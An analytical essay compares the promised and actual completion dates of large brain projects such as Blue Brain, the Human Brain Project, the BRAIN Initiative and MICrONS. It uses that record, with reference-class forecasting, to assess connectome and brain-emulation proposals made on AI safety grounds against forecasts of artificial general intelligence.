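Most of the 62 students who had a deadline for their academic task met it but finished later than they had predicted. The deadline was 12.9 days away on average, and they expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Similarly, the Human Brain Project opened its platforms in the year its first contract phase ended, while nobody enforced the date in Markram's 2009 lecture. This single comparison cannot prove that enforcement made the difference.

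In one study, 78 students spoke their thoughts aloud while making a forecast. About 71 per cent of the thoughts were plans for the task, 3 per cent were about possible problems and 7 per cent were about past experience. The students chose more temporary and more specific causes to explain their own past lateness than to explain their friends'.

The fourth study tried to correct the bias. Students had to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour.

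| Instructions before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished on time | Typical error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recall similar past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recall them and describe how this one could go the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering the past made little difference until the students had to connect it to the new task. Making that connection removed the bias but didn't make individual forecasts more accurate, because students now guessed too late as often as too early. An outside view may therefore correct the average of many forecasts without showing when a particular project will finish.

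In the last study, other people who predicted when these students would finish tended to be too pessimistic. Critics of brain projects are also outside observers, so they may be too pessimistic as well. Martin's forecast for the rodent brain was accurate, but Sejnowski called Blue Brain "bound to fail" before it produced its column.

The students had little at stake and worked alone for a few days or weeks. Later researchers found the same bias in work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a study of ways to correct it. Brain projects last a decade and involve hundreds of people competing for money.

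### Large projects and reference-class forecasting

The best-known data on large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management at Oxford. According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), his database covers more than 16,000 projects, of which 8.5 per cent met their original cost and time estimates. Only 0.5 per cent also produced the expected benefits. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the projects come from more than 20 fields and 136 countries and go back to 1910. They range from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants and include a scientific instrument, the James Webb Space Telescope, which went 450 per cent over budget.

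An older rule of thumb, in the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, is that about one megaproject in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers its benefits, so one in a thousand succeeds at all three. This calculation assumes that the three outcomes are unrelated, in which case only 1 per cent of projects would meet both their cost and time estimates, compared with 8.5 per cent in the database. Projects that meet one estimate probably tend to meet the others, which suggests that some kinds of project are much easier to forecast than others.

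*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006), an earlier study of transport projects, found average cost overruns of 44.7 per cent for railways, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads. These figures measure cost, not schedule. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that poor data and weak forecasting models could not be the main cause, because errors from those sources would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improved.

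His remedy, reference-class forecasting, turns Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a procedure for planners:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects that is large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find out how the results of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely result.

For example, a planner correcting only for the average overrun would add 44.7 per cent to the cost estimate for a new railway. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. None of the several hundred transport forecasts Flyvbjerg had reviewed used it.

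Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from Kahneman, who once worked on a new school curriculum in Israel. His team estimated that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, a schedule ratio of 3.2 to 5.3, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

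The method does not guarantee success. Flyvbjerg's team helped assess the risks of HS2, a British high-speed railway, but The Economist reported in 2023 that the railway's cost had doubled and that it would not carry passengers until the 2030s.

### The dated promises compared

The next table lists the promises from earlier sections that are precise enough for a schedule ratio. For results that had not arrived by December 2026, or by the date of the latest evidence, the ratio is a minimum.

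| Promise | Made | Due | Result | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data and tools** | | | | |
| Human Connectome Project: MRI scans of 1,200 adults | 2010 | 2015 | Delivered late | 1.2 |
| Human Brain Project: research platforms open | 2013 | 2016 | Delivered | About 1 |
| Brain Activity Map: record tens of thousands of neurons | March 2013 | March 2018 | Delivered by June 2014 | 0.25 at most |
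| Brain Activity Map: ten times as many | March 2013 | March 2023 | Delivered in 2021 | 0.8 |
| Brain Activity Map: a million neurons | March 2013 | March 2028 | Number delivered in 2021 | 0.6 |
| *BRAIN 2025*: census of mouse cell types | June 2014 | September 2025 | Delivered in 2023 | 0.8 |
| *BRAIN 2025*: record at least a million neurons in a mammal | June 2014 | September 2025 | Delivered in 2021 | 0.6 |
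| *BRAIN 2025*: integrated data archives | June 2014 | About 2020 | Not delivered by 2025 | At least 1.8 |
| *BRAIN 2025*: synapse-level map of a zebrafish brain | June 2014 | September 2020 | Not delivered | At least 2 |
| MICrONS: images of a cubic millimetre of cortex | 2016 | 2021 | Delivered slightly late | 1.1 |
| MICrONS: complete circuitry of the same tissue | 2016 | 2021 | Not delivered | At least 2.1 |
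| **Simulation and understanding** | | | | |
| Blue Brain: cortical column | May 2006 | May 2008 | Delivered | 1 at most |
| Markram's lecture: human brain | July 2009 | July 2019 | Replaced | At least 1.7 |
| Markram's chart: complete rodent brain | June 2012 | End of 2014 | Not delivered | At least 5.8 |
| Markram's chart: complete human brain | June 2012 | End of 2023 | Replaced | At least 1.3 |
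| *BRAIN 2025*: detailed account of learning | June 2014 | September 2020 | Not delivered by 2024 | At least 1.5 |

The rodent brain has by far the highest ratio of actual to promised time, but the exact value depends on choices unrelated to neuroscience. The strict reading used in the table treats the promise as still unmet, so the ratio is a minimum that rises every month. The loose reading accepts Blue Brain's 2024 methods as meeting the promise. Counting in months from the June 2012 article then gives a ratio of 5, and counting in whole calendar years gives 6, because the promise allowed two years and the work took twelve.

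Short deadlines also inflate the ratio. A ten-year delay gives a ratio of 5 if the promised date was two and a half years away, but only 2 if it was ten years away. Percentages are useful for comparing different kinds of project, as Kahneman and Tversky recommended, but they exaggerate the lateness of projects with short deadlines.

### What to do with results that never arrived

Nine of the sixteen results in the table arrived, with an average schedule ratio of about 0.8. Counting only those would make brain projects seem to finish early. The thesis study by Buehler and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Its average excluded four of the 37 students, who had still not finished two semesters (about 240 days) after the survey. Even if all four had submitted on day 240, including them would have raised the average from 55.5 days to about 75.

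Including the minimum ratios in an average is better than leaving them out, but it is still too optimistic because it assumes that every missing result will arrive tomorrow. The median, about 1.15, avoids this problem. All seven missing results are already above it, so it will not change however late they are.

Even so, a median ratio of 1.15 would be a misleading guide to the next brain project. Two of the missing results are human brain simulations that both projects have given up. Their ratios will keep rising although nobody in either project is working on them, so the ratios no longer measure delay in any useful sense. The curriculum expert reported separately how many teams gave up and how long the others took, and the same approach suits brain projects.

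The sixteen rows also cover fewer than sixteen separate cases. Two are about simulating a human brain, and three rest on recordings that Vaziri's laboratory published in 2021. Keeping one row from each group leaves thirteen cases, of which five arrived on time, two arrived slightly late and six have not arrived. The median ratio is 1.2. If these thirteen were a random sample from a large set of brain projects, the result would fit a true on-time rate anywhere between about 18 and 65 per cent.

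The table includes the famous failures because they are famous and the BRAIN Initiative's goals because they had numbers and dates, so it is not a random sample. The 2014 plan contained dozens of milestones, and choosing different ones could raise or lower the median. Flyvbjerg's first step requires a class large enough for statistics, but there have been too few large brain projects to make one, so the table supports a rough correction at best.

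### Honest optimism or deliberate understatement

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about why forecasts are wrong. In a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo attributed late and over-budget projects mainly to optimism. Flyvbjerg replied that they had underrated deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. Kahneman and Lovallo answered that people often fail to learn from past mistakes, so decades of overruns do not prove deceit.

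Flyvbjerg (2021) writes in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that the two sides eventually agreed that both causes operate. Optimism dominates when little is at stake, and strategic misrepresentation becomes more important as political pressure grows. Flyvbjerg expects strategic misrepresentation to be the main bias in the largest projects. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

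By that rule, a bid for €1 billion of European money is a likely place to find strategic misrepresentation. But strategic misrepresentation depends on what the bidders believed, which a rule about projects in general can't establish. The public record contains some evidence on each side.

Markram kept making similar forecasts when they no longer brought him a new prize, which is the strongest sign that his optimism was honest. In 2020, long after Blue Brain had separated from the Human Brain Project, he predicted a first draft of a mouse brain by 2024 to 2028. Blue Brain's FAQ later narrowed this to around 2024, and the team closed without publishing a draft. Like the students in Buehler and colleagues' research, he also attributed the delay to circumstances outside his control, such as slow data sharing by other scientists. Neuroscientists did share data slowly, though, so his explanation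 may be partly true.

The evidence for strategic misrepresentation mostly concerns timing and audience. The applicants' full proposal was due in May 2012, Waldrop reported, and Markram's article with the dated chart appeared in *Scientific American* the next month, while the Commission was still choosing the winners. In the same article, Markram wrote that a tool to simulate the human brain might be "a long way off". The early doubts that Frégnac attributes to most participants in the Human Brain Project also suggest strategic misrepresentation.

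None of this shows that Markram doubted his own dates. Frégnac was describing the participants in general. The boldest dates appeared in a lecture and a magazine, while the official proposals were more careful. Someone who wanted to mislead the reviewers would more likely have put those dates in the proposals. However, the public dates may have been meant to influence politicians, who also read magazines.

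The planning fallacy in its strict sense also fits Markram poorly, because it applies only to planners who know that most similar projects ran late. In 2009 nobody had tried to simulate a whole brain in detail, and Markram's only comparable project, the cortical column, had finished on time. He wrongly assumed that the same method would keep working at a much larger scale. He might have expected delays if he had taken an outside view based on large computing or research projects, but he would first have had to accept that Blue Brain belonged in that class.

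### Selection, goal drift and funding

A contest can produce an overoptimistic winner even if every applicant is honest. Suppose a project will take twenty years and six teams estimate 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 years. The average estimate is exactly right, so the applicants as a group are not optimistic. But if the judges prefer the fastest promised result, they will choose the ten-year estimate, and the schedule ratio will be 2.

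Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, blames the overpromising in the Human Brain Project on the extreme competition for the billion euros. The Commission also invited bold bids, since the flagships were meant to take on challenges at the limits of what then seemed feasible. The selection of bids therefore probably helps explain why a simulated human brain became a flagship's main goal.

Selection explains less about the ten-year promise, which Markram made in July 2009, five months before the EU announced the contest. He sat on the advisory group that endorsed the scheme, so he may have known the contest was coming, but Blue Brain already had Swiss funding. If the contest had been the main problem, the graphene flagship, which also won it, should have had similar trouble. According to its final report, it delivered most of the applications it had promised. Frégnac thinks it succeeded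 mostly because it focused purely on technology and ran as an industrial project.

Goal drift is a different kind of explanation because it hides missed deadlines rather than causing them. Judged by the infrastructure goals in its final assessment, the Human Brain Project appears to have met its deadlines. Frégnac thinks vague slogans such as "building a digital brain" helped administrators because they could be reinterpreted if the first goals failed. He adds that by the end of a ten-year project, so much money has gone into it that it is "doomed to succeed", whatever it has produced. He says some of the Commission officials who oversaw the Human Brain Project shared this view.

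He also thinks ten years is a convenient length, because it is short enough to persuade funders that they will live to see the result. If the project fails, its leaders can say that they needed more money or time, and if technology advances, they can revise the plan. By the time he wrote in 2021, Blue Brain's official end point had moved to 2050, which is about four times as far from the 2009 lecture as the promised ten years. The project closed in 2024, so no team is now working towards that date.

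When a project's leaders quietly replace a goal, reviewers never score the original deadline as missed. Later planners who take an outside view, basing their forecast on how similar projects went, then have no record of that failure to learn from.

Funding cuts explain few of the misses in the table. The BRAIN Initiative's budget was still growing in 2020, when its milestones for understanding learning and mapping the zebrafish brain were due. Blue Brain had steady Swiss funding while it worked on the mouse brain. The Human Brain Project received only about half the money EPFL had estimated in 2013, but its leaders dropped the cell-level simulation after the mediators called it overly ambitious.

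MICrONS is the only clear case in which more money might have met the goal. Proofreading every neuron in the map would have taken one person about 1,700 working years. At the $25 hourly wage used earlier in the estimate for a whole mouse brain, this would have cost about $84 million, nearly as much as IARPA committed to all three teams. The planners had never budgeted for this work, so the shortfall did not come from a funding cut. They seem to have expected software to do most of the work, which is a typical inside-view assumption.

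More evidence could separate these explanations, and some of it probably already exists in archives.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Internal schedules that match the public dates | Private estimates much later than the public ones |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Drafts or e-mails in which planners shorten a date to please a funder | The same dates in private notes, written when no money was at stake |
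| Selection | Losing bids with more cautious promises than the winner's | Losing bids that were just as bold |
| Goal drift | Final reviews that leave out the original goals | Final reviews that score every original goal |
| Funding cuts | Projects that fell behind only after losing money | Equally late projects with full funding |

Selection is the easiest explanation to test, because a researcher could compare the dated promises in the two winning flagship bids with those in the proposals of the four losing finalists. Strategic misrepresentation is the hardest to establish, because planners rarely write down that they are understating how long a project will take.

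### The Human Genome Project as a counter-case

Markram and Collins both compared their plans with the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and was supposed to take fifteen years. In April 2003, after about twelve and a half years, its leaders announced that the sequence was complete, a schedule ratio of 0.83. The project is a counterexample to any general theory that big science always runs late.

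Frégnac attributes the Human Genome Project's success to planners who started from a technology that was already feasible and then industrialised it. Progress was also easy to measure, because researchers knew roughly how many letters of DNA there were and could report each year how many they had read. Better machines later reduced the cost of reading each letter, so a slow start did not ruin the schedule.

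Even this success depends on how strictly one reads the promise. The 2003 sequence left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that sequencing machines could not yet read. Other researchers filled these gaps almost two decades later. If "complete" had meant every letter, the ratio of actual to promised time would have been about 2.

The genome project delivered its data early, but the medical understanding that was supposed to follow did not arrive on a similar schedule. The project's supporters hoped to find the genetic causes of brain diseases and mental illness. Frégnac writes that scientists later recognised these hopes as naive, because genes act together with many other influences.

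The same distinction fits the brain projects fairly well. They delivered on eight of their eleven promises of data and tools, but on only one of their five promises of simulation or understanding. With so few cases, however, this pattern could easily change. If each of the five had had an even chance of arriving, four or more would have failed about 19 per cent of the time.

The exceptions suggest that meeting a deadline depended less on whether a project promised a simulation or data than on whether it had a method that was practical at the promised scale. The column that arrived was a simulation, but Markram's team already had a working method and 10,000 neurons to apply it to. The zebrafish map and the MICrONS circuitry are data, and their progress can be measured by counting neurons. But each neuron needs proofreading, and the cost of proofreading one had not fallen nearly enough. The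 mouse cell atlas, by contrast, relied on sequencing, which had become cheap partly because of the genome project. NIH's data archives are unfinished for a different reason. Connecting them requires nine groups to agree on common standards, which machines don't make easier.

A dated promise therefore seems most reliable when researchers already have a working method, can count what they produce and can expect the cost of each unit to fall. The Allen Institute took a similar approach to its brain atlases. According to Frégnac, it worked in ten-year phases so that it could choose a new focus once the first atlases were online. He mentions no dated targets, so there is no ratio to calculate.

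A rule like this is easy to find after seeing the results, and Flyvbjerg lists hindsight among the ten most important biases in project management. A fairer test is to apply it to promises that are not yet due. Lichtman's team is due to image ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain by August 2028 and already has a working method. If the rule holds, the images will probably arrive roughly on time, but the proofread wiring will probably be late. Researchers are also supposed to record a million neurons by a much less invasive method by March 2028. They can already record that many, but they do not yet have a way to do it in a mouse without replacing a piece of skull, so under the same rule they will miss the date.

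## What the record implies for brain research proposed on AI safety grounds

Some researchers now seek money for brain projects because they think the results would make advanced AI safer. They propose wiring diagrams, simulations and studies of brain circuits, much like the projects since 2005, so the record of those projects can help funders judge the proposed dates. Delays would also do more harm to these projects than they did to Blue Brain. A wiring diagram of a mouse brain is useful to neuroscientists even if it arrives ten years late, but it cannot influence the design of AI systems that companies have already built.

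### Whole brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's Oxford University roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), estimated when computers would be fast enough to emulate a human brain. They did not know how much biological detail an emulation needs, so they listed eleven levels, from a few hundred large modules down to quantum physics. For most levels, they calculated the required computing speed and extrapolated from past trends to estimate when machines would reach it. The table shows three of the levels.

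| Level of detail | Operations a second | Year on the supercomputer trend | Year on the trend for ordinary computers costing $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons that fire spikes | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Neurons with branches and ion channels | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins inside each part of the cell | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that if neuron models with branches and ion channels are detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before 2050, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. Its first supercomputer date has already passed. Frontier reached 10^18 operations a second in 2022, for a schedule ratio of about 1.3. The roadmap's estimate of the computing power needed to simulate detailed neurons also looks reasonable, since the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku implies about 2 × 10^21 operations a second for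 a human brain.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) was too hopeful about biology. It saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate at the time, but nobody has yet completed an emulation that reproduces an animal's full behaviour. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its 302 neurons, for a few minutes (Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*).

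In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) later ran many random scenarios for funding, scanning, computing and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, assuming it is feasible at all.

In their executive summary, Zanichelli and colleagues set priorities but give no completion date. Schons, who led that project, has since offered his own dates.

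| Emulated brain | Date | Cost | His margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | In three to eight years (2029 to 2034) | About $100 million | None stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

Schons calls the mouse and human dates optimistic, and each depends on success with a smaller brain first. They are close to the dates forecast in 2008, so the forecast has hardly slipped in eighteen years, although his margin for the human brain extends to the late 2090s. His cost estimates are less consistent. Elsewhere in the essay he extrapolates about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram alone, at current equipment prices, which is more than he allows for the whole emulation.

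Sandberg and Bostrom gave scientific, economic and philosophical reasons for emulation but did not include AI safety. Zanichelli and colleagues mention it as one of several motives, because the behaviour of an AI built like a human brain might be easier to align with human values. They distinguish such an AI from a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style without working internally like the writer's brain.

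Schons began his research for AI safety reasons. He is now less certain of them because AI is developing so quickly, and he gives more weight to the benefits for science and medicine.

The company Eon Systems has kept the safety motive, presenting its work as *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. In 2026 its researchers connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body that walked, groomed and drank, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Eon aims to emulate a mouse next and eventually a human. Schons is more cautious about the 2024 fly model behind the demonstration, noting that its creators silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding and that the model could not learn.

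### Mapping the circuits behind innate drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, wants neuroscientists to map the hypothalamus and brainstem first. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two systems. One makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, includes the cortex, and learns from scratch. The other, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not, and Byrnes thinks it contains the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts.

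He fears that engineers will copy the brain's learning methods before anyone knows how these drives work. They might then want to build an AI that feels compassion and not know how. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that wiring diagrams would help prevent this. In the cortex, a connectome mostly records what an animal has learned and reveals little about how it learns. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, he expects hundreds of specialised circuits whose wiring would be very informative. Better maps should therefore help safety research more than efforts to build powerful AI.

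Byrnes gives no costs, but he calls it "not crazy" to hope for complete primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory behind the fly map replied that a mouse connectome might take roughly a decade, and that even this was somewhat optimistic. Byrnes answered that he had meant only that his dates were possible. By December 2026 no team had mapped a whole mouse brain, so a complete primate connectome in the 2020s looks very unlikely. Byrnes's forecast is still hard to score as wrong, because he attached no probability to it.

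In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a similar idea and ask Congress for $30 million a year for five years, $150 million in total, to map the brains of five small mammals. These are a male and a female mouse; a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; a territorial tree shrew; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. By comparing the five, researchers could see which reward circuits all the animals share and which are linked to a particular kind of social life.

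Many AI systems learn from reward signals, numbers that score their performance, and a badly chosen reward can lead to bad behaviour. Mammals have several reward circuits that compete with and check each other, and Marblestone and Payne think designers could make AI safer by borrowing from that arrangement.

They would hold the project to yearly milestones:

1. Install the microscopes and release images of 10 cubic millimetres of brain.
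2. Deliver a "fully segmented" connectome of the male mouse, labelled with cell types and the main chemical signals.
3. Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer.
4. Add three more species and invite AI safety researchers to search the maps for useful circuits.
5. Finish the datasets and open the facility to outside users.

This plan is far easier to score than most earlier ones, but two details are vague. The female mouse has no milestone of its own, and "segmented" normally means that software has divided the images into separate cells, which happens before proofreading. By that standard, MICrONS delivered its map in 2021, when almost all of its axons were uncorrected.

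Both men have a stake in the plan. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up the kind of organisation they want Congress to fund, and Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology.

### Tools, grants and other proposals

Mineault and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review a wider set of approaches. They think brains may show engineers how to build robust and safe intelligence, and that better tools and data would also speed up neuroscience. In their closing recommendations, they call many of the approaches "speculative" and propose no date for a safer AI system. They suggest that a national laboratory, a non-profit or a start-up should build the tools and datasets.

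Some funding is already available for brain research proposed on AI safety grounds. The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, reviews applications four times a year for its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*. One past award gave seed funding to a project on how individual neurons turn inputs into outputs, work that Foresight linked to whole brain emulation.

New brain models also still attract money for reasons other than AI safety. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the model would be useful or feasible.

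| Proposal | Main deliverable | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Human emulation | Before 2050, if detailed neuron models are enough | No total for the whole effort in their conclusions |
| Schons | Human emulation | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Byrnes | Primate, then human connectomes | Hoped for in the 2020s and 2030s | None |
| Marblestone and Payne | Five small-mammal connectomes | Five years after funding | $150 million |
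| Mineault and colleagues | Tools, data and research on several approaches | None in the closing recommendations | None in the closing recommendations |

### A worked example

Marblestone and Payne's plan is the best one to test because it has a countable product and a deadline. If Congress funds it and work starts in January 2027, which is optimistic, the male mouse brain is due at the end of 2028 and all five brains at the end of 2031.

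The past deliverables closest to those proposed on AI safety grounds are synapse-level maps. MICrONS produced its images and automatic tracing with a schedule ratio (elapsed time divided by promised time) of 1.1. The complete circuit map of the same tissue is still unfinished, so its ratio is at least 2.1. The zebrafish map that NIH's working group wanted by 2020 is at about 2 so far. These three results, two of them minimums, give a rough range rather than a distribution.

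Scaling by a ratio also gives a smaller delay when the deadline is short. The MICrONS circuitry is already about five and a half years late, but applying the same ratio to a two-year promise adds only 2.2 years. The last column of the table therefore adds the delay in years instead.

| Deliverable | Promised | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 2.1 | Five and a half years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male mouse | End of 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |
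| All five brains | End of 2031 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2037 | Mid-2037 |

The dates in the last two columns are the earliest that the record supports, because the delays behind them are still growing.

Project timelines can be compared with a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Five years gives a fast date of 2031 and twenty gives a slow date of 2046. These dates rest on one person's judgement, not a survey, but the gap between them shows how much the forecast affects whether a project would finish before AGI.

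If AGI arrives on the fast date, a segmented map of a male mouse brain would be ready about two years earlier, provided the project ran nearly to schedule. A proofread map would be ready in the same year as AGI at best, and the comparison between species would come too late. If AGI arrives on the slow date, even finishing the project in mid-2037 would leave more than eight years to use the maps.

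Using the maps would take time as well. Byrnes expects "lots of interpretive labor" and further experiments after the mapping. Marblestone and Payne schedule a public search for useful circuits in the fourth year but set no date for a reward design that an AI company could test. Past projects provide no ratio of actual to promised time for this step. Only one of their five dated promises of simulation or understanding was ever fulfilled, and IARPA never got the machine-learning algorithms it wanted from MICrONS.

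Even without any correction, Schons's optimistic date for human emulation, the late 2040s, is later than the slow forecast. He also expects the first emulations to be generic brains built from many individuals, which would not reproduce any particular person's values.

### Whether AI makes the old ratios obsolete

The main reason to distrust the ratio of 2.1 is that it comes from proofreading, the step that AI is speeding up most. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, Google's tracing system, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who both work on such maps, expect AI to drive much of the field's further progress.

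An 80-fold cut in proofreading labor may not be enough for this budget. Proofreading a mouse brain by hand would take about 1.4 million person-years, at 500 corrections per neuron. The cut would leave 17,500 person-years, which would cost about $875 million at $25 an hour.

Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a person's work, proofreading a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost about $186 million. Marblestone and Payne think a mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million, or about 43 cents for each of the brain's 70 million neurons. The two estimates for proofreading alone are $2.70 and $12.50 per neuron, roughly six and thirty times as much.

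They hope to close the gap with E11 Bio's protein barcodes. Each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins, which coloured antibodies then reveal, so software can match separated pieces of the same cell by colour. This would help repair broken axons, which take proofreaders the most time. Even if software does nearly all the proofreading, Schons, who is sympathetic, expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than the budget for all five brains.

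Imaging is a separate problem. The plan relies on expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can see synapses. According to the analyst who forecast AGI, the most advanced version that labels all the cells took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres. One microscope would therefore cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and imaging a mouse brain in a year would take 385 microscopes. Faster existing microscopes could reduce this to about seven, but they do not yet have the resolution to trace every neuron.

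Eon says it can already scan one cubic millimetre a month and is getting faster, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. At that rate, scanning a mouse brain would take 42 years.

Software cannot remove the physical steps. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply through dozens of interdependent stages, because chemistry and physics set the pace of much of the work. Estimates based on past projects may therefore be too long for proofreading and too short for imaging. MICrONS achieved its ratio of 1.1 with established electron microscopes on less than one cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain.

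### Smaller targets and partial results

Safety researchers may not need to map a whole brain. If the hypothalamus and brainstem make up less than 10 per cent of a mouse's brain, they occupy at most 50 cubic millimetres. That is five times the volume Lichtman's team is due to image by 2028. Mapping it would take a tenth of the work of a whole mouse brain, although many axons leave the region and proofreaders would have to decide where to stop following them.

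A mouse may also be the wrong animal to map. Byrnes has "serious concerns" that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A tenth of a human brain could be as much as 120,000 cubic millimetres, the volume of 240 whole mouse brains. Choosing a narrow target therefore makes the mouse map more likely to be finished on time but does little to bring a human map closer.

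Partial results can help if researchers collect them in the right order. The worm's wiring diagram guided experiments long before anyone understood the animal, and MICrONS researchers found a general wiring rule from only a few proofread axons. But Marblestone and Payne consider existing fragments of cortex insufficient for AI design because the fragments leave out the deep reward structures. By the same reasoning, their 10-cubic-millimetre pilot would be more valuable to safety researchers if it came from the hypothalamus, but they do not specify where they would take it.

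### Whether small, focused teams do better

Marblestone and Payne want a focused research organisation, which is a non-profit with full-time staff, one technical goal and a fixed lifetime. Such organisations typically start with $50 million to $100 million and run for five to seven years, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*. Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend them, because building a mapping pipeline is closer to engineering than to ordinary academic research.

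A single team with one goal and a fixed end date does avoid some of the Human Brain Project's troubles, because it has fewer partners to satisfy and can't as easily keep going under a new mission. But project size does not predict success in this record. Blue Brain was one team at one institute and never published its model of the mouse brain, whereas the Human Genome Project was a large consortium and finished early. The MICrONS teams were small and had five-year plans, but they still fell short of their goal of mapping the complete circuitry.

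E11 Bio, which Payne and Todd Huffman founded in 2021, is the closest test, but it is incomplete. It has produced the barcodes but still hopes to make whole mouse connectomes feasible.

An organisation with a fixed five-year lifetime would close with its work less than half done if its plan had a schedule ratio of 2.1. Congress would then have to pay for a successor or accept an unfinished map.

### If the work pays off only when AI slows down

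The 2026 essay's more basic objection to funding emulation is that AGI would probably arrive first and then do the remaining research much faster, making most of the early work obsolete. The analyst estimates that AI could complete a human emulation roughly a year after AGI, and that $100 million spent beforehand would shorten that year by only about 0.3 months. Companies would meanwhile keep improving ordinary AI, which would be much cheaper to run. Emulations could matter only if governments had agreed to pause AI development and the pause lasted long enough.

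The analyst's calculation is simple. Suppose a pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months, and early funding saves *Δ* months. The saving matters only if the pause would have collapsed during those *Δ* months, which has a probability of about

*h* × *Δ* × *e*^(−*hT*).

This is highest when *h* equals 1/*T*, where it becomes *Δ* / (*eT*), or about 0.9 per cent with *Δ* at 0.3 and *T* at 12. The analyst lowers it to 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. Multiplying that by a 1 per cent chance that such a pause happens and emulations prove useful, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction if they arrive in time, gives a reduction in catastrophic risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

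Several of these inputs are guesses, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten. The analyst used an AI model for the rough estimates and disclosed that the model had written most of the appendices. The reasoning, that saving a few days helps only if those days decide the outcome, is sounder than the numbers.

The objection is much weaker against maps of reward circuits, which are meant to inform AI designers before AGI arrives. The analyst accepts that neuroscientists could learn about these circuits long before anyone completes an emulation, but doubts that emulated brains would teach AI developers much about human values beyond what they can learn from living people and language models.

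Brain research could also make AI more dangerous. Byrnes thinks that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build a brain-like AI sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues more broadly against emulation research, with a possible exception for connectomics that does not try to uncover the brain's learning methods. A proposal to map the hypothalamus is easier to defend on these grounds than one to emulate a whole brain.

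### What a well-calibrated proposal would state

Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a useful standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, "falsifiable design", under which people who propose an untested technology should list their untested assumptions and the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. The record since 2005 suggests four more specific requirements. Marblestone and Payne's plan shows what each would change.

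| Requirement | In the plan | A version that outsiders could score |
|---|---|---|
| Countable deliverable | A "fully segmented" male-mouse connectome | A stated share of axons traced to their ends, checked by outsiders in a random sample of neurons |
| Date | End of the second year | One date with a 50 per cent chance and a later one with a 90 per cent chance |
| Unit cost | Nearer to $30 million per brain | A maximum cost per proofread neuron, measured in the pilot |
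| Changed goals | No rule | A public list of the original goals, with a dated reason for each change and a final verdict on every goal |

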